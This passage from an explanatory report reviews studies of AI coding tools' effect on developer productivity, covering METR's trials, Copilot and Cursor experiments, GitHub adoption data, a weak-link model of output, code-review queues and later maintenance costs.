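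Both confidence intervals in the rerun include zero, so even at face value the trial does not establish a time saving. The change from +19% to −18% is large, but it compares all sixteen original developers with the ten who returned, and the six who did not may have been different. The interval for the returning developers also overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial.

### Why METR does not trust the rerun

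METR's main concern is that more developers than before refused to take part, even though they could choose the tasks themselves and would have had to do only half of them without AI. Those who refused are likely to be the developers who expect the most from AI, so the trial probably underrepresents them.

Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

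Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, a saving of 10%. The other four take five hours each by hand and one hour with AI. All ten would take 32 hours by hand and 14.8 with AI, a saving of 54%. If she keeps the four long tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of 10%. Random assignment does not correct this, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks she submits.

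The lower pay probably made both problems worse. A developer who would have done tedious work for $150 an hour may not do it for $50. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the bigger cause, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of theirs. If people give up on the longest of these tasks, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

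Some developers worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, and found it hard to report the time spent on each. Becker also explained to Latent Space that allowing or forbidding AI one task at a time no longer makes sense if a developer normally works on several together. Working on several tasks at once was rare in early 2025.

Finally, some developers said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests and documents they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Tasks that took the same time might therefore have produced different amounts of useful work.

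METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. Where that conclusion rests on refusals and withheld tasks, it depends on whether people who expect more from AI actually gain more. The first trial gives some support for this, since developers overestimated the benefit of AI but could partly tell which tasks suited it. The rerun also supports it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest.

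TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these would have gained about as much as the best of those observed, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This is a rough guess based on assumptions TFD chose to favour a large effect, but it is still far below the tenfold saving that one participant expected on the tasks he avoided. If many of the missing tasks were like those, the true figure could be much higher, but the trial's data cannot show whether it is.

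METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants and considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### When nobody wants to be the comparison group

A trial can measure how long work would have taken without AI only if someone agrees to do it by hand. As the tools improve, developers give up more by agreeing, and the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI drop out first.

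So the measured effect can stay the same while the real one grows. If a better agent cuts two of the developer's six remaining tasks from 1.8 hours to half an hour, her saving on all ten tasks rises from 54% to 62%. But if she now withholds those two as well, the measured saving stays at 10%. This bias was probably small in early 2025, and it will be larger in any later trial of the same design.

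METR listed several ways to change the design. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more people to take part. Another option is to assign each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, so that nobody can choose which tasks to submit. This would make recruitment harder, because developers who dislike doing half their work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more. It would also make the estimate less precise, because it compares different people with each other.

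Giving all developers the same fixed task prevents them from holding tasks back, but it loses the realism that made the first trial valuable. METR did this in its November 2026 pilot, which compared two models and gave everyone AI.

METR's other plans don't use a comparison group. It intends to keep testing what agents can do alone, which is relevant to productivity but does not measure how much faster a person becomes. It also plans to use records of real work. METR (2026) made an early attempt, estimating time savings from a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, but the transcripts left out work they did with other AI tools. It is also using questionnaires, despite what the first trial showed about self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*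 (2026) draws on evidence from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers had found most informative.

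## From code written to software released

METR's trials timed single tasks, but an employer pays for a developer's whole week. A tool that halves the time for one task adds nothing to the week's results if the developer spends the time saved waiting for a colleague. Researchers estimate output per developer, the amount of work one person completes in a given time, by counting items in a project's records.

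### The units of output

The usual units are, in order, lines of code, commits, pull requests, projects, releases and use by customers. Suppose the developer at the online shop used to write 2,000 lines a month, in 20 commits and 8 pull requests, and the shop published one release a month. She then starts using an agent, which writes longer code than she did and adds tests, so she now produces 8,000 lines a month. She makes 40 commits and opens 12 pull requests, but her colleague has time to review only 9. The shop still publishes one release, which contains 9 changes instead of 8, and customers use the site about as much as before.

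One programmer's lines of code have risen by 300%, her commits by 100%, the pull requests she opens by 50% and those merged into the main code by 12.5%. The number of releases and customer use have not changed. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that carries over to a later one. Here, pass-through from pull requests opened to pull requests merged was a quarter, and pass-through to the number of releases was zero.

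The later units are closer to what an employer wants, but they have drawbacks as measures. A count of releases doesn't reflect their size, so the ninth change doesn't affect it. Customer use depends on prices, advertising and competitors as well as on the code.

### Three company experiments with Copilot

The largest randomised evidence on programmers' output at work concerns the 2022 and 2023 versions of Copilot, which only offered code completion. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments that three companies had run to help decide whether to adopt it.

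Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States, and emailed a random half of them an invitation to use Copilot. Accenture, a consultancy, started in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. It gave 61% of them access, offered them training and asked managers to encourage use. The third company, an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer, invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order during September and October 2023, so some teams had Copilot six weeks before others.

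Cui and colleagues treated each pull request as one completed task, because an organisation's norms for how much work belongs in one tend to stay stable over time. Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

| Company | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests among users | 95% confidence interval |
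|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined figure of 26% gives more weight to the more precise experiments. Microsoft accounts for about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer for about 6%, although the manufacturer had most of the developers. The 26% is therefore largely a result about Microsoft, and the headline count of 4,867 developers overstates the evidence behind it.

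### From access to use

The companies randomised access, but they could not make anyone use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. In April the company gave everyone else access, because word of such tools had spread and the comparison group was asking for them. So the two groups differed widely in their use of Copilot for only a couple of months.

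Over the first 29 weeks, Microsoft's invited developers completed 3.9% more pull requests than the others, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The difference in use between the groups averaged about 18 percentage points. Dividing the increase by this difference, as the first section explained, gives an effect of use of 22%, with a standard error of 22 points.

To recover some precision, Cui and colleagues also used later data and gave most weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups. This produced the 27% for Microsoft in the table. The estimate applies to developers who took up Copilot because the company offered it, and they may not be typical. Those who respond to such an email could be the developers with the most to gain, or those who write little code and have more time for email.

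### Why nearly 5,000 developers were not enough

Low take-up made the tools' effect hard to measure, and so did irregular output. Microsoft's developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week before the experiment, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in 63% of the weeks in the data a developer completed none. One Microsoft account recorded 892 in a single week. At Accenture the average was 0.13, or about one every eight weeks. With output this irregular, a 25% difference is hard to tell from chance, even with thousands of people.

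The other measures are no clearer. Commits rose by 14%, but the confidence interval includes zero. Builds, which turn code into a program that can run, rose by 38%. This may mean that developers did more work, or that they were accepting suggestions and then compiling to check whether the code worked. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

Accenture also ran an earlier experiment, which it abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. No record of who used Copilot survives, so the estimate relies on cautious assumptions about use. It shows a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this experiment would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

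Cui and colleagues also estimated the gain without relying on random assignment, by comparing adopters with people who had not yet adopted, regardless of who had been invited. The combined gain was only 6%, and the estimate was far more precise, with a standard error of 1.7 points. At Microsoft this method gave 8% where the experiment gave 27%, and at Accenture it gave 53% where the experiment gave 18%. The experimental estimates are noisy enough that chance could explain some of these gaps. But because the method can give estimates that are too low or too high, subtracting a standard amount would not correct studies that compare adopters and non-adopters without random assignment.

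A 26% rise in output is compatible with the 2022 trial in which Copilot cut the time developers took to write a web server by 55.8%. If developers spent 37% of their working time on similar coding, Copilot would free about 21% of their week, and spending that time on the same mix of work would raise output by 26%. Cui and colleagues similarly suggest that the two results differ because coding is only part of the job and Copilot is less suited to some of it.

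### Merged pull requests at companies using Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied a newer tool, the agent in the code editor Cursor, using data on tens of thousands of its users. According to Schulz's summary on Cursor's own site, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Sarkar compared organisations that already used Cursor before the agent existed with organisations that did not use Cursor during the period. After the agent became Cursor's default mode, the first group merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend in the second.

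Merged pull requests are a better measure than opened ones because a colleague has normally accepted the work. The average number of lines and files in each did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that developers were splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The first group already had Cursor's earlier features, so the 39% is roughly what the agent added to those features, not the gain over working without AI.

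However, the study did not assign companies to Cursor at random. Early adopters may also have been hiring or growing faster, and some of the comparison companies were probably using other AI tools. A merge also does not necessarily give customers something new. LeadDev, a trade publication, noted that the example requests in the study included refactoring large files (reorganising code without changing what it does), adding documentation and drafting test plans. Such work may be worth doing, but it does not add features.

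Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes a follow-up with Sarkar at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, which found that better models increased demand for AI. Developers sent 44% more messages a week to Cursor's agent after the model releases of late 2025, and the increase was concentrated in more complex tasks. Message counts measure how much developers use the tool rather than how much work they finish.

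### One hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues followed output through more stages than anyone else. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's private records of Copilot use. To study autocomplete, they used data on about 14,000 people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. To identify when developers adopted agents, they looked for the first trace in public work, such as a Claude Code instruction file or a pull request opened by Codex, and for the first use of Copilot's agent mode in Microsoft's data. The largest group, about 57,000 people, had adopted GitHub's autonomous agent.

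The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier (see the first section) and measured each person's weekly output as a percentage of their average over the 11 weeks before adoption. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because earlier weeks are misleading while people experiment with a new tool. In the first week of using an interactive agent, commits were 259% above normal.

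People who adopt an autonomous agent usually use an interactive one too, so the researchers credited commits in the autonomous agent's own pull requests to that agent and any rise in the developer's other commits to the interactive one. The table gives the percentage gain at each stage. The last column is the sum of the unrounded gains from the three generations.

| Unit (per week) | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
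|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests opened | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | none possible | 30 |

The paper's headline figures come from these sums. Commits rose 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with autonomous agents too. The gain shrank to about 50% for projects and 30% for releases, so the gain in releases was about a sixth of the gain in commits. Autonomous agents have no entry for releases because they cannot publish them.

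The study did not follow anyone from using no AI to using all three generations of tools. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed in 2022, and the other figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025, many of whom had probably used autocomplete for years. If all of them had, the gains would multiply instead of adding up, and the rise in commits would be about 230%.

In the last two rows, "Projects" means the number of different projects a developer contributed to in a week, not the number she finished. "Releases" counts the projects she had worked on in the previous twelve weeks that published a release that week, even if someone else published it. A team that releases on the first of every month would show no gain, however much more it put into each release. The 30% is therefore a rise in how often software is released, and the amount of new software could have risen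 by more.

The gains in releases also varied by tool. Claude Code users' projects released 29% more often, while the changes for Codex and Copilot's agent mode were close to zero. The researchers cannot tell whether the difference reflects the tools or the people who chose them.

### Testing the GitHub results

To check whether developers were simply adopting tools at the start of busy periods, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for GitHub Pro and Docker, two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and adopting it leaves a file in the project, much as adopting Claude Code does. Adoption of each product was followed by a burst of activity that soon faded. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which could be chance, and 23% higher for Docker.

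Even if the whole Docker effect were due to busy periods, interactive agents would still have raised commits by about 86%. The same test casts more doubt on the gains at later stages. Docker adopters' projects released 12% more often, compared with 10% for autocomplete and 20% for interactive agents. Docker is meant to make software easier to ship, so some of its 12% is probably real. But the test leaves little confidence that autocomplete raised releases at all, and the gain from interactive agents could be as small as about 8%.

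The timing of the gains is better evidence that the tools caused them. The gain in commits rose sharply among the earliest users of Claude Code after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, but it stayed flat among the earliest Copilot subscribers in 2022, whose underlying model did not change.

Demirer and colleagues also regard their autocomplete result as consistent with the company experiments, but they compare a 36% rise in commits with a 26% rise in pull requests. Commits rose by 36% on GitHub and 14% in the companies, while pull requests rose by 11% on GitHub and 26% in the companies. The company figures are so imprecise that the intervals overlap on both measures. However, there is no sign in the company figures that the gain shrinks between commits and pull requests.

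The averages may also be a poor guide to the effect on full-time professionals. The researchers averaged percentage changes, so every developer counts equally. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although their combined output has risen by only 11%. The typical agent adopter made two or three public commits a week, and less active developers gained more. In a separate calculation for interactive agents, the tenth of developers with the most commits beforehand made 12% more, while the tenth with the most releases showed no change in releases.

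Finally, the data cover only public projects, so they exclude companies' internal software. In November 2025, they included about a quarter of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, and 73% of those people's use of it. The agents studied date from 2025 and are now at least a year old.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues then looked at software released to the public. Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The monthly number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but it recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no change.

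They measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly stable for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and that of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

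The new apps may be worse than the old ones, or they may be as good but competing for the same limited attention. The data cannot separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time for people to discover an app and for its maker to improve it. The researchers argue that the extra apps have not even given people something better suited to their tastes, since such apps would have found at least a small audience. That is reasonable for apps meant for the public, but an app built for a family or a five-person business could be valuable to its few users without ever reaching ten ratings.

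### The weak-link model

Demirer said in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. Software releases have not multiplied, as they would have if writing code were the only work involved. The weak-link model, which economists such as Michael Kremer and Charles Jones developed to explain differences between economies, offers a possible reason. When a product needs several kinds of work and one cannot replace another, the scarcest kind limits total output.

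In the version that Demirer and colleagues use, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as reading, testing and deciding. If the amount arriving grows by a factor x while human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor

Y = (w × x^ρ + 1 − w)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which output rises when the amount arriving rises by 1% from its original level. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. More exactly, it is the percentage by which a producer would change the ratio of the two inputs if their relative price changed by 1%. When σ is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

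The researchers' estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Take a single stage with equal weights, where x is the amount of code and human effort is fixed:

Y = (0.5x^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)

If code doubles, x^−3 is 1/8, the bracket is 0.5625, and output rises by 21%. If code triples, x^−3 is 1/27, the bracket is about 0.519, and output rises by 24%. As code grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5, so output can never rise by more than 26%, only slightly more than the gain from tripling the code.

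The conclusion depends heavily on σ, as the same stage with other values shows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain if code triples | Output gain if code is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 700% |
| 1 | 73% | no limit |

Extra human effort raises output much more once code is plentiful. At a σ of 0.25, tripling the code increases output by 24%, while tripling it and also spending 50% more time on reviewing and testing increases output by 82%.

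### How well the model fits

Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but Demirer and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. They estimated both numbers from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code and any later gain must come from that stage. Starting from the 228% rise in lines and applying the formula once for each of the five later stages gives gains of about 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

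With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, hardly more than autocomplete already has. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is right, agents must also help with later work. The measured gains in files, commits and pull requests also suggest this, since they were well above what the formula predicts from lines alone. Autonomous agents raised pull requests far more than the formula predicts, which is expected because they open pull requests themselves.

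The estimate of 0.25 is much less certain than the general finding that gains shrink. It comes from fitting two numbers to five results for one tool and assumes that every stage behaves alike, and the researchers call the model highly stylised. Gains among Docker adopters also fall steeply, from 183% for lines to 12% for releases, although Docker writes no code, so some of the shrinkage may come from the units. A busy developer can easily change three times as many lines in a week but is unlikely to work on three times as many projects.

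The model also keeps human effort at each stage fixed, which is more realistic over a few months than over several years. A developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing her colleagues' changes, and a company can hire testers or change how often it releases. Either would raise output above the example's 26% ceiling, even with the same tools.

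## Checking AI-written code before it is merged

Before a team merges AI-written code, more than one person has to spend time reading and testing it. This is the kind of work that limits output in the weak-link model.

### Whose time it takes

The developer who asked for the code reads and corrects what the tool produced. She also runs the program and looks for faults until she is willing to submit the change. Her reading time and testing time are hard to tell apart because a failed test sends her back to reading. A colleague then spends his own time reviewing the pull request, and reads it again if he sent it back.

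| Trial | Author's reading and correcting | Testing and debugging before submission | Colleague's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot web server, 2022 | Timed | Timed, until the set tests passed | Not part of the task |
| Google's engineers, 2024 | Timed | Timed, until the set tests passed | Not part of the task |
| METR's first trial, 2025 | Timed | Timed | Author's follow-up changes timed, reviewer's time left out |

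None of these trials timed reviewers, and studies that count pull requests don't time any work. In an experiment inside one company, review time can even distort the result. If developers with the tool submit more changes and colleagues in the comparison group review them, those colleagues have less time to write code. The gap between the two groups then widens even though the company has gained less.

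An employer pays for both the author's and the reviewer's hours, but reviewers are often the people who know the code best, and their time is scarcer. In an open-source project, the reviewer may be a volunteer who gets nothing from the time the author saved.

### Almost-correct code

Code that fails immediately wastes little time, because the developer sees the error and discards it. But code that handles most cases and gets one wrong takes longer to deal with, because someone has to find that case. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents named answers that are "almost right, but not quite" as a problem, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). These figures don't measure how many hours respondents lost, or whether the tools saved them more time elsewhere.

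Suppose a correct answer saves the developer 30 minutes, and an almost-correct one takes her 45 minutes longer than writing the code herself. She saves time overall as long as fewer than 40% of the answers are almost correct. At exactly 40%, the six correct answers in every ten save her 180 minutes, and the other four lose her 180. If she could spot the almost-correct answers at a glance, she would lose almost no time on them, so the time she saves depends heavily on how easy the output is to check.

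Many developers seem to work on this basis. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48% of the 14,304 people who answered the question on trust chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Of the rest, 16% trusted AI for many tasks but not important decisions, 16% only for low-risk tasks, and 7% for many tasks, including important decisions. The remaining 12%, approximately, did not trust it for most work.

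Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise in trust from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% a year later. Most of that rise could come from the change in wording. In 2025, developers chose between trusting and distrusting the accuracy of AI tools, and 46% distrusted it. A developer who checks everything might have answered "distrust" then and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" a year later without changing her mind.

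The 2026 respondents also used AI to find faults. Stack Overflow reported that 61% of those developing with AI used it for debugging, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes are harder to undo. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that about 73% rated AI useful or very useful for debugging and refactoring. This help partly offsets the time developers lose to faulty AI code, but neither survey measures the net effect.

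The sample is another reason for caution. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). In the survey, 64% of respondents said they now visit the site less for simple questions, so developers who take all their questions to an AI tool may be less likely to see the survey.

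InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, the software vendor that makes the issue tracker Jira. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, which would fit a shift of work from developers to their leaders. But the fall in reported savings is too steep to take at face value, since the tools improved over the same year, and developers who have used AI for a long time may have forgotten how long jobs took without it.

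### Agents at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows work from the code editor to the finished project. It uses data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data contain some 300 million events, including commits, pull requests, progress on Jira tasks, calendar meetings and use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

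The study is an event study of firms rather than individual developers. If one firm buys an agent in June and another in December, the second firm's record from June to December suggests what would have happened at the first without the agent. This comparison works only if the two firms were on similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this condition holds because the date of adoption depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The argument is plausible, but firms, like individual developers, may adopt a tool just as a big project begins.

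| Measure | Change after adopting assistants | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, could be chance | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, could be chance | +23% |
| Jira issues and epics finished | small rise, could be chance | small rise, could be chance |

In this section, "assistants" are tools that suggest code in the editor or answer questions in a chat. The gains are at the low end of recent estimates, probably because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm that had adopted the tool, including people who never used it.

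A team marks a Jira issue as resolved once its code is in use, and an epic is a group of issues that make up a whole feature or project. Both are therefore closer to what a firm sells than a pull request is. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, about half the 23% gain in pull requests.

A flat count of issues could hide real growth if the issues had become bigger. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. Their check cannot cover work that never becomes an issue. If an agent makes a small repair so quick that nobody records it, the repair counts as a pull request but adds nothing to the Jira figures.

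Chen and Stratton attribute the lost gain to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model, AI affects both the amount and the quality of the code developers submit. If quality drops, each change takes longer to review, so review can become the bottleneck even when the number of changes has risen only modestly.

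The slower reviews are good evidence that reviewers came under strain, but weaker evidence that review alone held back finished work, since the number of finished issues would also stay flat if a firm were too slow to decide what to build. When Jellyfish announced an earlier version of the study, which covered 500 companies, it said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. That may be compatible with the greater need for revision, because reviewers who spend more time and catch more faults before the merge can keep the merged code as good as before.

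The estimated effect of agents on firms' total employment, based on LinkedIn data, is close to zero and rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is also near zero but much less precise. It rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a 10% cut in engineers remains possible.

### Review as a queue

Modest increases in the number of code changes and the time each takes to review can create a backlog. Suppose one person at the online shop reviews every change and has 20 hours a week for it. Before the team uses agents, it submits 30 changes a week and each takes him half an hour to read, so he needs 15 hours. With agents, both figures rise by 20%, to 36 changes and 36 minutes each, so he needs 21.6 hours, more than he has.

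The reviewer can finish 33 changes in his 20 hours a week, so the team merges 11% more than before, although it submits 20% more. The backlog grows by almost three changes a week. After ten weeks, about 27 changes are waiting, and a new one waits four working days before he opens it.

Delays grow long before he runs out of hours, because changes arrive unevenly. Three that come in on Monday morning have to wait for one another even if Tuesday is quiet. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and widely varying reading times, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

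T = r / (1 − u)

where r is the average reading time and u is the share of his available hours that reading takes up.

| Changes per week | Reading time per change | Share of his 20 hours | Average time to finish a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 minutes | 75% | 2 hours |
| 33 | 33 minutes | 91% | 6 hours |
| 36 | 36 minutes | 108% | grows without limit |

The last column counts only the four hours a day he sets aside for review, so six hours means a day and a half. Increasing both the number of changes and the reading time by 10% has tripled the delay. A change he sends back rejoins the queue, so more revisions have the same effect as more changes.

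### Review at a company that doubled its pull requests

When changes pile up, reviewers read faster, find help or stop reading some of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found all three at a software company, based on 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

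The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Because the whole company changed at once, the researchers could only estimate how much of the increase was due to AI. They estimated that AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level, although two of their alternative methods gave a much smaller gain. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it did not limit spending on AI tools.

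The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total tripled, these shares imply that pull requests with a written comment from a colleague rose by roughly two-thirds, not much faster than the number of reviewers, while those without one roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment about doubled. Reviewers appear to be doing about the same amount of careful reading as before, though there is much more code to review.

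He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, whereas Chen and Stratton found more revisions across the firms they studied. The two studies made different kinds of comparison, and the company may have applied its label more often to certain kinds of change.

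The 20% is elapsed time, including hours when the change sat untouched, so it does not show that colleagues spent 20% longer reading. The figure probably understates the delay, though, because towards the end the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

### Agent-written changes in open projects

Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 finished pull requests made by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 popular public GitHub projects from May to July 2025. Most commonly, one person oversaw the agent's work by reviewing it, changing it or both. Review by several people was comparatively rare.

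With an autonomous agent, one person's check can replace both the author's reading and a colleague's review. This takes less work, but it removes the reader who did not ask for the change and might question it. The records include reviews, comments, commits and merges, so a colleague who only read the code does not appear in them.

The work also fell on few people. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors took part in any agent-written pull request. The share is low partly because "contributors" includes everyone who ever made a commit, and many of them left long ago.

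The pull requests come from a larger collection in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents up to August 2025. The collection includes 28,875 review verdicts, such as approvals or requests for changes, for the 33,596 pull requests in more popular projects. At least 14% of these therefore had no verdict, though some of that 14% were probably still open.

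Earlier studies found mixed effects on speed. Li and colleagues summarise studies in which pull requests involving ChatGPT closed much more slowly and needed heavier review. According to He and colleagues, studies of agent-written pull requests found that they merged faster than human ones but that projects accepted fewer of them. Both can be true if maintainers merge simple changes quickly and reject doubtful ones. Studies that time only merged changes leave out the time reviewers spend on rejected ones.

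### Can AI review clear the queue?

Companies that sell AI tools, and many that use them, try to relieve the review bottleneck with more AI. An AI review tool checks a change within minutes and comments on likely faults, which the author can fix before a colleague looks at the code. Automated tests run on every change and catch some errors without anyone reading the code.

In the queue example, the reviewer gets 36 changes a week and spends 36 minutes reading each. AI review would have to cut that reading time by about 28%, to 26 minutes, to bring the average review back to two hours. Alternatively, the team could merge a quarter of the changes without his review. He would then read 27 a week, which would fill 81% of his hours, and the average review would take a little over three hours.

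Data from the company that doubled its pull requests give AI review some support. Within months of the announcement, the share of changes reviewed by AI exceeded the share reviewed by humans. The company still merged about the same share of its changes as before, and the share it later reversed did not rise. If AI review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, that share should have risen.

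But the queue did not disappear. The time from first commit to merge increased across the company, and reviews with written comments never returned to their earlier speed. He and colleagues concluded that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers rather than by helping them review faster. Automated reviewers also wrote about half of all comments on pull requests. Much of the work of reading those comments and deciding which to act on falls on the code's author, whose time the tool was meant to save.

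The company's experience cannot show how good AI review is because there was no similar group without it. After June 2025, 82% of pull requests received an automated review, whether or not the programmers who wrote them used AI that month. A fair test would assign AI review to some changes at random and record the reviewers' reading time and the faults they missed.

Automated tests can miss an agent's mistakes when the agent also writes the tests. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 58% used AI to write or improve tests, according to Ardan Labs. Suppose the shop's agent misreads the request and leaves discounts out of the invoice total. If it also writes the test, the test will probably expect the same wrong total, and the change will pass. Someone who knows what the total should be still has to read either the code or the test. Reading the test is usually quicker, but this saves time only if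 that person confirms that the test checks the right thing.

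## Repair, upkeep and loss of skill after the merge

After a team merges code, someone still has to fix its faults, adapt it to new requirements and understand it well enough to do both. AI coding tools may increase or reduce this work, but studies that end at the merge don't measure that effect.

### Costs that arrive late

Suppose the shop's agent-written invoice layout passes review. A month later a customer with two discount codes gets a wrong total, and someone spends an afternoon fixing the defect. A colleague rewrites part of the layout because the shop already had code for formatting dates. The rest was quick to write but has so many special cases that every later change takes longer, a problem software engineers call technical debt. The developer who submitted the layout can't explain how it calculates the total, so she has to study the code before she can repair it.

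Set-task trials end when the tests pass, and METR's trials ended after review, so neither could measure later repair, upkeep or loss of skill. Much of this depends on changes that nobody has requested yet.

Upkeep is a large part of what software costs. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite an analysis by Boehm that put maintenance at around 70% of the total. If writing the code makes up the other 30%, and a tool saves a share s of that, the saving disappears once upkeep grows by

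g = 0.3 × s / 0.7

If upkeep makes up 70% of a program's lifetime cost and writing it the other 30%, a tool that halves the cost of writing saves no money overall once upkeep costs rise by about 21%. For a tool that cuts writing costs by 20%, the threshold is about 9%. The 70% share varies between projects, and upkeep costs could also fall if agents do some of the work.

### Do developers rewrite agent code sooner?

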